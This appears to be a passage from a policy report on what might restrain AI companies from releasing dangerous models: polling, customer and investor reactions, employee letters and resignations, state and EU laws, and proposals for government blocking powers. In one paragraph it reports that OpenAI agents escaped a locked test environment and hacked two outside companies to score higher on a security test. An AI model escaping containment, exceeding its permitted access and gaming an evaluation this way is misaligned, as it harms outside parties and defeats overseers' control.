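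The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, is the most useful poll for distinguishing the capability norm from the safeguards norm. When respondents chose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When they chose between the same ban and mandatory safety standards, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards. Most people who would accept a ban thus seem to prefer safeguards when both are offered.

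A company that released a dangerous model with plausible filters would probably face little public anger, while one that released it with no filters might face a lot. Poll respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. The question favoured the standards by describing them as preventing bioweapons and loss of control without mentioning higher prices or refused requests, but more neutral wording would hardly reverse so large a margin.

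People agree less about who should enforce the rules. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 Americans whom they would trust most to manage and operate highly capable AI systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Most of those who chose an institution preferred a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business.

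### Customers and investors

Customers could punish a reckless company much faster than voters could, by cancelling, but there is little sign that they do. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that 72 percent of Americans rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Yet after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, its chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores. Public disapproval evidently does not prevent a successful launch, although the people who downloaded the app may not have been the ones who worried, and worrying about China is different from worrying about safeguards.

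Some customers punish restraint instead. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that after the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic over military uses of its models, OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. That dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not about releasing one, but as in the two-developer game, one company held back and its rivals stood to gain the business.

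Private customers also dislike depending on a company that may withhold its product. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, written after Anthropic restricted Fable 5 and the government then suspended it, argues that these events are speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to find AI that nobody else can shut off. This is often an open-weight model. If the argument is right, when the makers of closed models hold back, some of their customers will switch to models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

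Amodei describes a more favourable effect, saying that responsible practices sometimes win customers as well as recruits. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Both statements may be true, but the second means that the customers Anthropic won by behaving responsibly did not always make up for the business it lost by doing so.

Investors' reactions are harder to predict. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its pause in November, though rumours of a technical breakthrough may have been the reason. A risky release could still frighten investors if it led to lawsuits or a government ban, so their reaction depends partly on what courts and governments are likely to do.

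A serious accident may have more influence than customers or investors. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". An accident like this gives people inside the company a reason for restraint, but only after something has gone wrong.

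### Employees

AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of skilled researchers, who could in principle refuse to work on a release they thought reckless. These researchers may also care more about safeguards than their employers' behaviour suggests. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI researchers imagined working at a company whose largest model they believed had developed subjective experience. When safeguards weren't mentioned, 54 percent supported the project. When researchers were told there were none, support fell to 22 percent and 56 percent were opposed. About 180 researchers read each version, so chance can't explain the gap. But the scenario was about an AI with experiences, not one that could help criminals, and it is easier to oppose an imaginary project than to confront a manager about a real one.

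Employees of rival companies have acted together. During the dispute with the Defense Department, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI. According to TechRadar, they accused the government of exploiting each company's fear that its rivals would give in, and argued that this could work only while staff did not know one another's positions. A company that will hold back only if its rivals do needs some confidence that they will. A letter like this can provide some of that confidence, but the signers did not control the contracts.

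On 28 July 2026 a much larger group published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all working at companies that build frontier models. Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

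Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter, so it was more an appeal to the government by staff and managers than a threat by staff against their managers. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down in September, and Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found "no new laws, no real enforcement" by the beginning of December.

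Other employees left. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed. It had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but attributed that decision to the model's test results.

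On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff at the leading companies to resign, as others had. This is risky because a wave of departures would deprive a company of skills and damage its reputation, but would also remove the people most likely to object to the next release. Threatening to resign probably restrains a company more than resigning does, because the company can still change its plans in response.

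*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of pressure inside the companies. More than two dozen sources said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. We can't infer from the report what share of the staff held these views, because people who talk to journalists are not a random sample.

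Six days after the report, Amodei announced the training delay and the pause in releases. The report can't have caused the delay, because an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned the delay to Mills. The internal debate behind the report may have contributed, though Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

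One option under discussion was to keep the most advanced models inside the companies permanently. This would satisfy a norm against public release but still let the companies use the models themselves. The Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Employees matter most in this case, because customers and journalists can't punish a deployment they don't know about.

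### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report such dangers. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Law or code | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
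| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Assess severe risks and go ahead only if they are acceptable |

The state laws mainly require disclosure, and none appears to forbid releasing a model just because it is dangerous. New York came closest in 2025, when its legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the prohibition.

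Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it, so it can still legally include a clause that relaxes its commitments if a competitor deploys first. Only a company that had promised to pause could be fined for going ahead, so the law may make companies keep their promises but also encourage them to promise less.

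The fines are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fortune reported in November, from a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. The largest first fine would be about 0.006 percent of that. If breaking the law raised the company's revenue by 1 percent for one quarter, it would gain an extra $170 million. The fine could still hurt the company through bad publicity, but the amount would be too small to affect its decision.

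The European penalties are much larger. Companies that sign the code promise not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable, although they set the criteria themselves. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company earning $17 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That could exceed the profit from a single risky release, if the Commission were willing to impose it on an American company.

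The largest penalty any government has imposed so far came from the June directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, not from these laws. If the 19 days without Fable 5 cost Anthropic only 1 percent of its revenue, at its third-quarter rate, the loss would be about $35 million, or 35 times New York's maximum first fine.

But a penalty supports a norm only if it falls on those who break it. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) notes that the United States had shown it could and would stop a model, but had not settled who should decide or what evidence should trigger a decision. OpenAI's comparable hacking model drew no visible objection. A company that can't tell which releases the government will punish may become more cautious or conclude that good relations with officials protect it better than safeguards do.

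### Proposals for binding limits

Two days before the June order, Amodei had proposed giving the government legal power to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) called his ideas far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that he modeled the proposal on aviation, where aircraft must pass a technical inspection before they enter service. The rules would cover only companies that train very large models and meet a size threshold, such as $500 million in AI revenue.

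His November proposals went further and would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve its successors. The government could block training and internal use as well as public releases, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

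A blocking power would raise the penalty and also give each company less reason to fear being left behind, because the law could stop its rivals too. Even a moderate penalty may then be enough. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability alone isn't enough.

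David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar argument about open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's products.

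The size test would exempt start-ups, which answers part of this objection, but not the part about open weights. A government that could block unsafe models would probably block some open-weight ones, and Anthropic would benefit. But an open-weight release can't be undone, so there is also a safety argument for the same rule. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else write the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

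Sacks had raised a different objection in September. Companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as the headline of Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, sums up his argument. Anthropic's delay in November showed he was right about a single company. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had asked for coordination between companies, and noted that some useful forms of it were legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law, so companies may need something close to government permission to slow down together.

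The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. This would probably require an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China. The group would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Using its model, it estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

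These estimates are very uncertain, and they measure when dangerous capabilities arrive rather than whether companies withhold them. Lifland mostly agrees with Amodei about releases. He expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. But he would rather leave the decision to a government than trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

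The main political obstacle is the rivalry with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the race as a central argument for limiting regulation in the United States and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expected power in Washington to shift soon and saw growing calls for restrictions. Voters already tell pollsters they would accept strict rules even if China might benefit. Politicians have little reason to act on those answers until people vote based on AI policy, but 74 percent of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expect AI to become a more important political issue.
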